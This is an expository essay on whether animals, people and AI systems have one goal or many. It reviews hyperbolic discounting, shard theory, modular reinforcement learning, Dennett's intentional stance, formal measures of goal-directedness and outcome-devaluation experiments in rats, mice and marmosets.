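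A simple mechanism can turn several goals into one stream of behaviour. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a simulation in which an agent moves among three green circles and a red one. Three subagents each have the goal of reaching a different green circle, and a fourth has a mild aversion to the red one. The agent makes whichever move has the highest expected value. When it gets close to a green circle, that circle's subagent is satisfied and another takes the lead, but the satisfaction gradually wears off, so the agent keeps travelling round the triangle, sometimes in a circuit and sometimes doubling back. If the programmer makes the aversion to red strong enough, the agent never reaches the top green circle. An observer might say that the agent was patrolling, although nothing in it represents a patrol. The agent compares its options on a single scale, but that scale,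 like the shopper's money, is a means of choosing between goals and need not be a goal itself.

### Interests that take turns

The psychiatrist George Ainslie finds conflict even where somebody seems to want only one kind of thing. Economists usually assume that people discount exponentially, by the same factor for each day of delay, as Keramati and Gutkin's animals do. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, report that behavioural research has repeatedly found a different pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, in which the value is roughly divided by the delay. The usual formula is

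V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value, A is the amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts.

Suppose that k is 1 per day. A payment of 50 now is worth 50, and a payment of 100 in three days is worth 100/4 = 25, so the person takes the 50. If both payments are ten days further away, the 50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so she would rather wait for the 100. Two days before the 50 is due, both payments are worth about 16.7, and after that she prefers the 50. An exponential discounter would never switch, because adding the same number of days to both delays multiplies both values by the same factor.

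Ainslie and Monterosso call the resulting relationship between a person's interests "limited warfare". While the long-range interest is in charge, it has a reason to restrict what the short-range one can do later, as when a drinker pours the whisky down the sink in the morning.

Ainslie also describes willpower as a bargain between these interests, in which people come to treat today's choice as a precedent for similar choices in future. Suppose the 50 is one day away and the 100 is four days away. Taken alone, they are worth 25 and 20, so the person prefers the 50. Now suppose she will face the same choice twice more, at four-day intervals, and expects to choose the same way each time. The three payments of 50 are together worth 25 + 8.3 + 5 = 38.3, while the three payments of 100 are worth 20 + 11.1 + 7.7 = 38.8. This gives her a reason to wait, but only while she believes that one lapse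 would lead to others.

Hyperbolic discounting is better evidence that preferences change over time than that people have many goals, since the person in the example might care only about money. But real temptations often involve conflicting goals, such as drinking and staying healthy, and the formula helps explain how someone can choose the nearer goal even when they have long thought the other more important.

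### Shard theory

Neither Ainslie's formula nor the simulation with the circles explains where particular goals come from. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain this. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, and generalises them to other occasions. The result is a disposition to favour plans that involve friends, which is active only in some contexts. Pope and Turner call this disposition a shard, and think human values are made up of shards.

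On this account, reward shapes people's goals without becoming their goal. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, an online discussion, reproduces a list of the theory's nine main claims, one of which is that shards generally care about things in the creature's model of the world rather than about sensations or reward. This gives pluralists a reply to hedonism, which the evolutionary argument did not. The football supporter refuses the pill because her past delight has taught her to care about the team, and the pill does nothing for the team. Another claim is that values depend heavily on the path by which they formed, so two people who began with the same reward system could end up wanting quite different things.

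The kibbutz case is hard to explain with the theory, because no obvious reward would have taught children to be uninterested in one another twenty years later. The reward system itself might respond differently to people who are familiar from infancy, but then inherited mechanisms would explain much of their lack of interest.

*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with research on learning in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book about farming will order differently in a restaurant she has never visited, where she has no history of rewards to guide her. For similar reasons, one contributor to the online discussion thinks shard theory describes animals better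 than adult humans.

The balance between shards may not last either. Another of the nine claims is that the shards most capable of acting like agents will come to control the creature's behaviour. If one shard gained complete control, the creature would then have a top-level goal, which some theorists expect of very capable AI systems.

Like several of the single-goal theories, shard theory also risks explaining nothing, because a theorist can postulate a new shard for each thing a person does. Correctly predicting somebody's values from a known history of rewards, before measuring those values, would be better evidence for the theory.

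### Separate learners for separate needs

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), whose simulations Yoshida and colleagues drew on, asked whether a creature benefits from having separate systems for separate needs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, they put a simulated creature on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The creature had four internal levels, one for each resource, which could stand for things like food and water. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. When the creature moved, each level rose by the amount of the matching resource in the new square. If it stayed where one resource was plentiful, the other levels ran down. It could see only the nine squares in its immediate surroundings and had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

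Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs of the same overall size. One had a single neural network that learned to estimate the future reward from each move. Its reward was the reduction in the creature's overall distance from all four set points, calculated with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The other had four smaller networks. Each received the same information as the single network but was rewarded only for bringing its own level closer to the set point. To choose a move, the program added the four networks' estimates for each direction and usually picked the direction with the highest total.

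Learning agents usually need to make random moves at first, or they may settle on the first tolerable routine they find. The single-network agent did better as the researchers lengthened this random phase from 1 step to 10,000. With a random phase of only one step, the four-network agent did at least as well as the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one need dominates, the agent goes to places where the other networks would not have taken it, and those networks learn from what it finds there.

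In another experiment, the researchers fixed the creature's fourth level at 20 halfway through its life, far above anything it had experienced. The four-network agent still kept its other three levels steady, but the single-network agent did not and showed no clear sign of recovering.

Dulberg and his colleagues tested more environments for *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). The agents with separate networks again explored without being made to, and coped well with changes in their surroundings. As the number of needs grew, they also kept their levels in balance better than agents with a single network. The researchers suggest that these advantages may explain why people have often described humans as having "multiple selves".

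The 2022 comparison was generous to the single-network agent, because the researchers chose settings that suited it and gave the same settings to its rival. But its failure when the fourth level was stuck may have had less to do with having one objective than with the formula used. If d is the gap between a level and its set point, the formula in the experiment was

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

With the fourth level stuck 15 above its set point, closing a gap of 1 in another level reduces D from √(15⁴ + 1) to √(15⁴), a reward of only about 0.002. In the four-network agent, the network responsible for that other level would still get a reward of 1. A single-network agent that minimised the plain sum of squared gaps would also get 1, so it might have coped much better.

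Still, the simulations suggest a reason selection might have favoured animals with separate systems for separate needs. We don't yet know whether real brains work like this, and researchers continue to use single-objective models to study how animals eat, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

### Whether many goals add up to one

The four-network agent adds its networks' estimates together with equal weight. A critic could say that the agent is really pursuing the total, and that the same is true of any creature that trades its goals against one another at fixed rates. For example, if a man values each hour with friends at 3 and each hour of sleep at 2, he acts so as to maximise

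U = 3f + 2s

where f is hours with friends and s is hours of sleep. The critic concludes that he has one goal after all, which is U.

Even with fixed rates, U isn't a top-level goal. Like any utility function, it only summarises his preferences, and he doesn't want friends or sleep in order to increase U. The critic has shown only that these goals are consistent with one another.

Pluralists also deny that the rates are fixed. Dulberg and colleagues point out that combining several objectives into one reward may be a bad idea if their relative importance is unknown or varies. The critic can easily accommodate some variation. If the man values sleep three times as highly after a night on duty, the critic can use a function in which the value of sleep depends on how tired he is. Keramati and Gutkin's formula already makes the value of food depend on hunger in this way.

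The hyperbolic discounter is harder to accommodate. She is choosing between 50 on one date and 100 three days later, and her ranking reverses as the first date approaches, even though the outcomes stay the same and she needn't be any hungrier or more tired. The critic can let the function depend on the day on which she chooses, but then she has a new function every day, and on Monday she may have good reason to stop herself from doing what she will want on Thursday. If the critic lets the function depend on anything at all, it can fit any behaviour and is as empty as the falling stone's reward.

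Sometimes no single utility function explains a system's behaviour, even though none of its goals has changed. *Selection processes for subagents* gives the example of a financial market in which a trade goes ahead only if it leaves nobody worse off. In general, no single utility function explains how such a market behaves, yet no outsider can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

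A single person could behave in the same way. Suppose a woman works near her parents and is offered a better-paid job far away. She will change jobs only if she loses neither money nor time with her parents, so she stays where she is. If she had started in the distant job, she would have stayed there too. A slightly higher salary in the distant job would not persuade her to move, though it should if she found the two jobs equally good. A utility function over the jobs can describe her choices only if it also takes account of which job she already has. How often people choose like this is a question for experiments.

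## The case that goals are a way of describing behaviour

An electrician once explained to the philosopher Daniel Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning. He said that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so the solution was to make a better path more obvious. The advice was sensible even though lightning doesn't want anything.

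Some theorists think that talk about the goals of animals and people is more a way of describing behaviour than we suppose. If so, the argument over whether a creature has one goal or many may partly be about which description is more useful. But these theorists disagree about how much of our ordinary talk about goals is true. Dennett thinks that people and many animals really do have goals, because describing them in this way predicts what they do, and there is nothing more to having a goal than that. Okasha suspects that we project goals onto many kinds of biological processes, but accepts that people and some animals act on goals they mentally represent. The ethologist David McFarland thought that neither animals nor people have goals.

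### The intentional stance

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The first uses physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The second uses the thing's design, as when someone sets an alarm clock without needing to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given what it could have noticed, then what it ought to want, and expects it to act on those beliefs and desires.

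Dennett's list of basic human wants includes survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. He says that naming any one of these usually ends a series of "why?" questions. So people who take the intentional stance towards one another normally start by attributing several basic wants rather than a single one.

Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably, and in enough variety, has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense. He considers the objection that someone could say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He answers that the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its desires to fit. The stance does add predictive power for a chess player, who usually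 has a great many legal moves. Assuming that she wants to win narrows them to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

Robert Nozick suggested a harder case, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do by tracking particles, without mentioning our goals. Dennett replies that they would fail to see that many different movements can have the same result. When a broker orders 500 shares by telephone, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers, but the market would have responded in the same way to countless other movements that placed the same order. Or suppose a woman hears from her husband on the telephone that he is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating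 everything that happens on the way, including every near-collision.

Observers can choose whether to take the stance, but their choice doesn't determine whether it works. Dennett also thinks that a creature's insides matter. A simple thermostat could be rewired to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its inner states are about heat. If engineers gave it eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop around for fuel, it would suit almost no job except heating that room. Dennett is willing to say that such a device represents its surroundings.

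But most people who talk about represented goals think the representation causes the behaviour. Bennett, in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, compares inferring what is in an animal's mind to inferring from sudden darkness that a fuse has blown. A blown fuse puts out the lights whether or not anyone finds it useful to say that it has blown. If a goal is only a pattern in a creature's behaviour, it is hard to see how the goal could cause that behaviour.

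Dennett also accepts that two interpretations of a person may work equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) builds this into a mathematical framework, in which a theorist studying an unfamiliar robot looks for every goal that would make sense of its actions. Dennett's view removes the dispute between hedonists and pluralists only where their predictions agree. They still disagree about whether the football supporter will take the pill. Okasha points out that no experiment could detect the difference, if there is one, between really having a goal and behaving in every respect as if one had it.

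### Goals projected onto nature

Okasha's own argument is about goals in the endpoint sense, in which a tadpole has the goal of becoming a frog. Mayr and Nagel assumed that such goals are real and argued only about how to define them. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt this assumption. Biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed" outside neuroscience and psychology, though they often talk about functions. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salamander regrows a leg or a salmon finds its stream. And psychologists have found that people, from an early age, tend to see purposes where there are none.

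The only relevant thing that a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the immune system's production of T cells have in common may be that they all remind us of somebody trying to do something.

The psychological findings are weak evidence on their own. People see faces in clouds, but that doesn't show that faces aren't real. The variety of the processes is better evidence, but biologists find "wing" a useful category even though birds and insects build their wings quite differently. Okasha also allows that the processes would form a real class if his proposal about inner representations covered all of them. For the tadpole, this would probably mean that its genes represent a frog, which is controversial. Tugby resists the whole argument and holds that goals are real features of the world that can't be reduced to anything else.

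The projection argument doesn't apply to every claim about what animals want. Okasha reasons that if inner representations cause much of what people do, shared ancestry and similar nervous systems make it likely that such representations also cause some of what other animals do. He thinks the charge of anthropomorphism is fair only in some cases, such as *Portia*, a spider that seems to plan its detours.

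### Goals as a mistake

According to Okasha, Kennedy went further in 1992. He thought that attributing conscious mental states to animals was always anthropomorphic and never supported by the data. His view did not deny that people have goals.

According to Okasha, McFarland denied that even humans have goals, and held that our belief in them is a delusion that natural selection has programmed into us. He seems to have held this view because he didn't believe in mental representations at all, since he couldn't see how to reconcile everyday talk of beliefs and desires with what neuroscientists find in the brain. The philosopher Paul Churchland had defended a similar position, eliminative materialism.

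In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues, 1989), three scientists and three philosophers debated goals and intentions. McFarland questioned whether scientists who study animal behaviour need either concept. Alan Montefiore replied that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without them. Denis Noble took a position between the two. Drawing on physiology and computer science, he argued that intentions don't cause events in the nerves, but that intentionality is still responsible for our actions.

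McFarland's explanation of why people falsely believe in goals weakens his conclusion that they have none. Selection would favour the false belief only if it were useful, and its most obvious use is predicting what other people will do. For Dennett, having goals means being predictable in this way, whereas McFarland thought a goal had to be a representation, so the two could agree about every fact of brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether people have goals. Even on McFarland's definition, his conclusion follows only if brains contain no representations of wanted outcomes. That is an empirical claim, and the difficulty of matching everyday words to neurons doesn't establish it.

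### Any behaviour maximises something

Dennett's lectern has a mathematical counterpart in the made-to-measure reward that even a falling stone maximises. The AI researcher Rohin Shah uses the same construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, against the idea that a very intelligent machine must have goals because its choices would be consistent. Suppose that an observer knows what an agent would do in every possible situation. Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next action, and π(h) the action that the agent takes after h. Now define a utility function:

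U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

U gives the agent 1 at every step, so its total over any number of steps, T, is T. This is the highest possible total, because no agent can get more than 1 at a step. An agent that does something else at any step gets 0 for that step and finishes with less. The first agent therefore maximises U perfectly.

The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so it works for any behaviour. If the agent sometimes tosses a coin between two actions, U can equal 1 for either of them. Shah applies the proof to a robot that only twitches, and to an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with A. Both maximise a utility function, though neither seems to have a goal.

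In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) mention an even simpler function, which gives 0 to everything. All behaviour maximises it, because all behaviour gets the same score. They add that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

Theorists who want to say something about a creature by calling it a maximiser have to rule out functions like these.

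Theorists can require that utility depend on outcomes in the world and not on actions, which excludes the twitching robot's reward for twitching. But this restriction can also exclude ordinary goals. A walker may want to go out by one road and come home by the other, and no ranking of the places she could be will express that goal. Letting utility depend on the whole history of the walk would express it, but would also readmit trivial functions such as the robot's reward for twitching.

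Another option is to require that the goal be simple. A goal that lists every twitch a robot makes is as long as the record of its behaviour, whereas "it wants the cheese" is short and also applies to mazes not yet built. Shah expects that an agent that contained an explicit utility function and maximised it would usually look goal-directed, because a function that fits inside the agent would have to be fairly simple.

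The strictest requirement is success in new situations. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, gives the example of an animal whose goal is to escape from leopards. Roughly, whenever this animal registers that an action would get it away from a leopard, it does that action. Suppose it has only ever escaped by climbing trees. One observer says that its goal is to escape, and another says that it climbs when it smells leopard. They then put it where the trees are too thin to hold it but there is a burrow nearby. The first observer expects it to go down the burrow and the second expects it to climb, so attributing the goal here does more than label what the animal has already done.

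### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which an observer calculates in three steps.

1. The observer decides which of the creature's choices to look at and which outcome it might care about, then lists candidate utility functions over that outcome.
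2. For each candidate, the observer imagines a range of agents that all have this utility function but differ in competence. In a single choice, the probability that such an agent takes an action is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the average utility that the action brings. If β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β rises it takes the best action more and more reliably.
3. The observer finds the candidate and the β that best predict what the creature actually does, and subtracts the accuracy of pure guesswork.

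The formula in the second step gives the most random behaviour, or maximum entropy, that still achieves a given average utility. It therefore assumes as little as possible about the creature apart from its goal and its competence. Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action taken, so the score for one choice among n actions is

score = average of ln(predicted probability) − ln(1/n)

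Suppose that a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally often on the left and on the right. It moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The candidate utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. An imaginary agent with this utility moves towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

This equals 0.8 when β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the value that best predicts the mouse's behaviour. The accuracy is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guesswork gives each direction a probability of ½, so its accuracy is ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the observer had used an agent that gets the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the accuracy would have been −0.54 and the score 0.15.

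One way to understand the 0.19 is to imagine watching the mouse ten times and seeing it go towards the cheese eight times. That record is about seven times as probable if the mouse is a fairly competent cheese-seeker as it would be if the mouse were guessing, and 7 is roughly e^(10 × 0.19).

The score depends on which outcome the observer has in mind. The table compares five mice, first on whether they get the cheese and then on whether they end up on the left.

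| What the mouse does | Score for cheese | Score for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict what it does. The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score for goal-directedness, because it is unlikely to do this by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes that result can give such a mouse a negative score.

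The trivial utility function fails here only because the observer didn't count the mouse's actions as outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues concede that every fixed way of behaving gets the highest possible score when measured on its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless.

One test of the measure used a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid beside a cliff, in a wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. As more of the agent's moves became random, the score fell towards zero. In a second test, the agent's behaviour stayed optimal while the goal was widened from one square to four. The score for the stated goal fell again, because more ways of behaving now led to success, so success was weaker evidence of trying. But when a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed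 for the nearest goal squares, as though it wanted those in particular.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result relevant to terminal goals. Suppose a mouse can affect next week's meals only through the food it has stored by tomorrow. It will then score at least as high for tomorrow's store as for next week's meals, even if it stores food only so that it can eat next week. A high score therefore doesn't show that a creature wants something for its own sake, and a set of high scores wouldn't show whether the creature was pursuing all those things for the sake of one goal.

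Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, make the claim informative in a different way, by looking for sparse rewards. These are given in only a few situations, whereas the trivial function gives a reward at every step. In one version, they generate some behaviour at random and some by optimising for a sparse reward, then train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier gives a new piece of behaviour a probability of 0.8 of coming from a sparse reward, that behaviour scores 0.8/0.2 = 4. In tests on artificial environments with ten states, high-scoring behaviour tended to keep moving and to pass through states with many exits, so the measure might suit a hunting animal better than a hen sitting on her eggs.

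### Whether a score can be objective

Abel and colleagues think that every such measure depends on the person using it. Every system maximises something, so an observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary. The observer must also decide where the agent ends, for example whether a stick is part of the person wielding it. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

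Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not want cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. An observer can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and a score for "cheese" doesn't settle which description is right. The calculations soon become unmanageable when a second mouse is competing for the cheese, because if one mouse walks away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They conclude that a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property that the system has on its own.

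The score is relative to a model, but this is less of a problem than it sounds, because two observers who agree on the choices, the outcome and the candidate utilities will calculate the same score for the mouse. Similarly, speed is relative to a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame will agree about the speed of a train.

Goal descriptions can also turn out to be wrong. Suppose the cheese has always been on the left and the mouse has always gone left. "It wants cheese" and "it wants to be on the left" both score 0.69. If somebody moves the cheese to the right, the two descriptions predict opposite moves, and which way the mouse goes doesn't depend on anyone's choice of framework. Similar tests can settle many of the finer questions. For example, an experimenter can offer the mouse bread as well, to find out whether it wants cheese or only relief from hunger. If two descriptions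 would never lead to different behaviour, Dennett would say that there is nothing left to find out. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures may be useful in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions.

The practical limits are more serious. The right goal may not be on the list of candidates, so a low score doesn't show that a creature has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues' method also requires testing different ways of behaving in the creature's environment, which is easy in a simulation but very hard in the wild. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experimenters who design the environments themselves can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if they can observe everything and the agent maximises its utility perfectly in both old and new environments, which no real mouse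 does.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so the mouse scores zero for seeking cheese, however hard it searches. The same problem arises with the salmon whose stream has dried up. To tell whether the mouse is seeking cheese, the experimenter has to add cheese to the grid or examine the mouse's internal workings.

It can also be hard to identify a system's goal by looking inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given their raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. They infer that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, though they accept that another kind of classifier might have done better. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues' finding that cells in the brains of mice track the animal's progress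 through a task, which they think suggests that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it. But it is hard to see how a brain could register progress without also registering, in some form, what counts as reaching the goal.

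## Do animals and people act for the outcomes they expect?

A hungry rat presses a lever, receives a food pellet and eats it. Soon it is pressing steadily. It may be pressing to get food, or only because food followed pressing in the past and the sight of the lever now triggers the action, much as people flick a light switch even when they know the bulb has burned out. The rat presses the lever in both cases, so watching it doesn't show which explanation is right. Around 1980, psychologists at Cambridge devised an experiment that distinguishes between them.

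### Belief and desire

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, count an action as goal-directed if it depends both on whether the animal currently wants the outcome (the desire criterion) and on the animal's knowledge that the action causes that outcome (the belief criterion). Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, require belief and desire to work together, so that a change in what the animal wants alters the action through its knowledge of what the action causes.

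An animal's behaviour can depend on how much it wants something without being an attempt to get it. A dog dribbles when it hears somebody open a tin of food, and it dribbles less after a large meal because it wants food less. But it doesn't dribble in order to get food.

Some critics think the belief criterion is too strict. Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed it in 1990, and Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal might keep believing in an action that worked only 30 per cent of the time. They also thought that a real belief or desire might cause behaviour that wasn't a rational means to anything. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill argues that no single model fits every case of purposive action, so there must be at least two kinds. *GOALIATH*, which sets out a general theory of goal-directed behaviour, says the Heyes and Dickinson definition carries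 "unnecessary theoretical overhead".

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, reply that people attribute beliefs and desires so readily that we need criteria for when not to. Otherwise we will end up attributing to sunflowers a desire to face the sun. An animal that follows a fixed rule usually behaves sensibly in its natural surroundings, because the rule evolved to suit them, so experimenters can tell a rule from a goal only in unusual surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson admit that an animal with a goal may still fail their tests, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Passing is therefore much stronger evidence for a goal than failing is against one.

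### Turning a rat against its reward

In outcome devaluation experiments, researchers make an outcome less desirable and then test whether the action that produced it declines. Adams and Dickinson did this in three steps in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981).

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, which was sugar for some rats and grain for others. They also received the other kind free, whatever they did.
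2. The experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused to eat it. In the experimental group this was the kind that the lever had produced. In the control group it was the free kind.
3. They put the lever back and counted how often the rats pressed it, without giving them any pellets.

According to the habit account, each reward during training strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The link contains no information about the pellet, so both groups should press equally often, even though the experimental group now dislikes the pellets. According to the goal account, a rat in the experimental group knows that the lever produces sugar pellets and that sugar pellets are now disgusting, so it should press less than a rat in the control group.

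The experimental group pressed less than the control group, whether the rats had been given the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. Illness alone can't explain the difference, since the control rats had been ill too and had also developed an aversion to one of their foods. Later tests confirmed that this aversion was about as strong as the experimental group's.

The lack of pellets in the third step is essential. If the lever had still delivered them, a rat in the experimental group would have pressed, found a disgusting pellet in the tray, and learned to press less. An unpleasant result could also weaken a habit, so the decline would not have been evidence of a goal. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately. The drawback is that rats stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers food, whatever they think of the food. *Making habits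 measurable beyond what they are not* (Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues) warns that the difference between groups is often largest early in the test, so the conclusion can depend on how many minutes a researcher analyses.

Many later experiments use each animal as its own control. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a typical version. A rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then eats or drinks its fill of one of them. When both actions are next available, but neither is rewarded, the rat does less of the one that used to produce the food it has just had. General tiredness or fullness would not explain this, because it would reduce both actions.

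These results challenge McFarland's doubt that research on animal behaviour needs the concept of a goal. Something inside the rat has to carry information about which food follows which action, and the rat's behaviour has to depend on how much it now wants that food. That is very close to what most people mean by a represented goal.

### Making the action unnecessary

Someone who presses the button at a road crossing has a reason to stop if she finds that the lights change just as often when she doesn't press it, however much she wants to cross. Contingency degradation tests whether an animal responds to this kind of discovery. The experimenter keeps the value of the outcome the same but starts delivering it even when the animal doesn't act.

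Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling one's world*, tried this with marmosets, small South American monkeys. The monkeys touched a cross on a screen to earn juice, strawberry in some sessions and blackcurrant in others. The researchers divided each 12-minute session into one-second intervals. In one example, a monkey that touched the cross during an interval had a 0.1 probability of getting juice. In ordinary sessions, it got no juice during intervals when it didn't touch the cross.

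In the test sessions, the monkeys also received free strawberry juice, with a probability of 0.067 in each second without a touch. A touch therefore raised the probability of strawberry only from 0.067 to 0.1 for a monkey working for strawberry, while it still raised the probability of blackcurrant from 0 to 0.1 for a monkey working for blackcurrant. Juice followed touches equally often in both cases, so the simplest habit account predicts that both monkeys will go on touching the cross at the same rate, whereas the goal account predicts that only the monkey working for strawberry will slow down.

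The monkeys touched the cross less when the free juice was the kind they were working for. Free juice of the other kind made no measurable difference, which suggests that they weren't just full or distracted. But monkeys given extra strawberry juice may get tired of strawberry in particular, in which case the test would again be measuring desire and not belief. The sharper decline began fairly early in the sessions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

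Duan and colleagues also injected drugs that temporarily silenced small regions of the monkeys' brains. When they silenced area 24, part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the monkeys now touched the cross as much for strawberry as for blackcurrant. Silencing part of the caudate nucleus, which receives connections from area 24, had a similar effect, but silencing three other regions at the front of the brain did not. Each comparison involved only three or four monkeys, but the pattern suggests that particular circuits track what an action causes.

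### When value stops mattering

Researchers had tried devaluation on lever-pressing rats before 1981 and found no effect. Perez and Dickinson attribute these failures to how the lever delivered food. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food. The earlier experiments had used interval schedules, in which food becomes available only after some time has passed and the next press collects it, roughly as a flower refills with nectar between visits.

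If B is the number of presses per minute and Y is the number of pellets per minute, a ratio schedule gives

Y = nB

where n is the chance that a press pays. A common formula for an interval schedule is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average interval before food becomes available and a depends on how the animal spaces its presses. The table takes n as 0.1, t as one minute and a as 1.

| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio schedule | Pellets per minute, interval schedule |
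|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.98 |

A rat on the ratio schedule doubles its food by pressing twice as fast. A rat on the interval schedule that is already pressing 10 times a minute gains almost nothing by pressing faster. It still gets no pellets without pressing, but if it never pauses for long, it has little chance to notice this.

In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues paired rats on ratio and interval schedules so that each press had the same chance of producing food. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the ratio group but not in the interval group. The result was the same when they matched the amount of food per minute instead. Perez and Dickinson therefore propose that a rat learns what its action causes from the correlation between how much it has recently pressed and how much food it has received. People seem to learn in a similar way. Phil Reed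 asked volunteers to press the space bar in an imaginary investment task, and those on ratio schedules judged the key more effective than those on interval schedules did, even when the payoffs were matched.

Long training can also make an action insensitive to the value of its outcome, as Adams reported in 1982 and Dickinson and others confirmed in 1995. Dickinson had argued in 1985 that this happens because a well-practised rat presses at a steady rate and so stops experiencing what happens when it presses less, not because of the amount of practice itself. This would help explain why rats that train with two levers, each producing a different food, remain sensitive to value even on interval schedules. While such a rat presses one lever, it is not pressing the other and gets none of that lever's food. Kosaki and Dickinson found that these rats were still sensitive when only one lever was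 present in the test.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) showed the effect of long training in mice whose heads were held still, which should let researchers watch the same brain cells as a habit forms. The 27 mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, and trained on the final interval schedule for either two days or seven. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes to drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had been earning, and before a second test it had the other flavour. The briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been earning than after drinking the other one, while the mice with long training pressed about the same amount either way.

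In another test, the drink came by itself every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the wait. The mice with long training pressed more than the others and so received fewer drinks. When the researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region that earlier work had linked to habit, these mice again adjusted their pressing to the drink's value and to the new rule. This suggests that the mice still knew what the lever did, but habit had overridden that knowledge.

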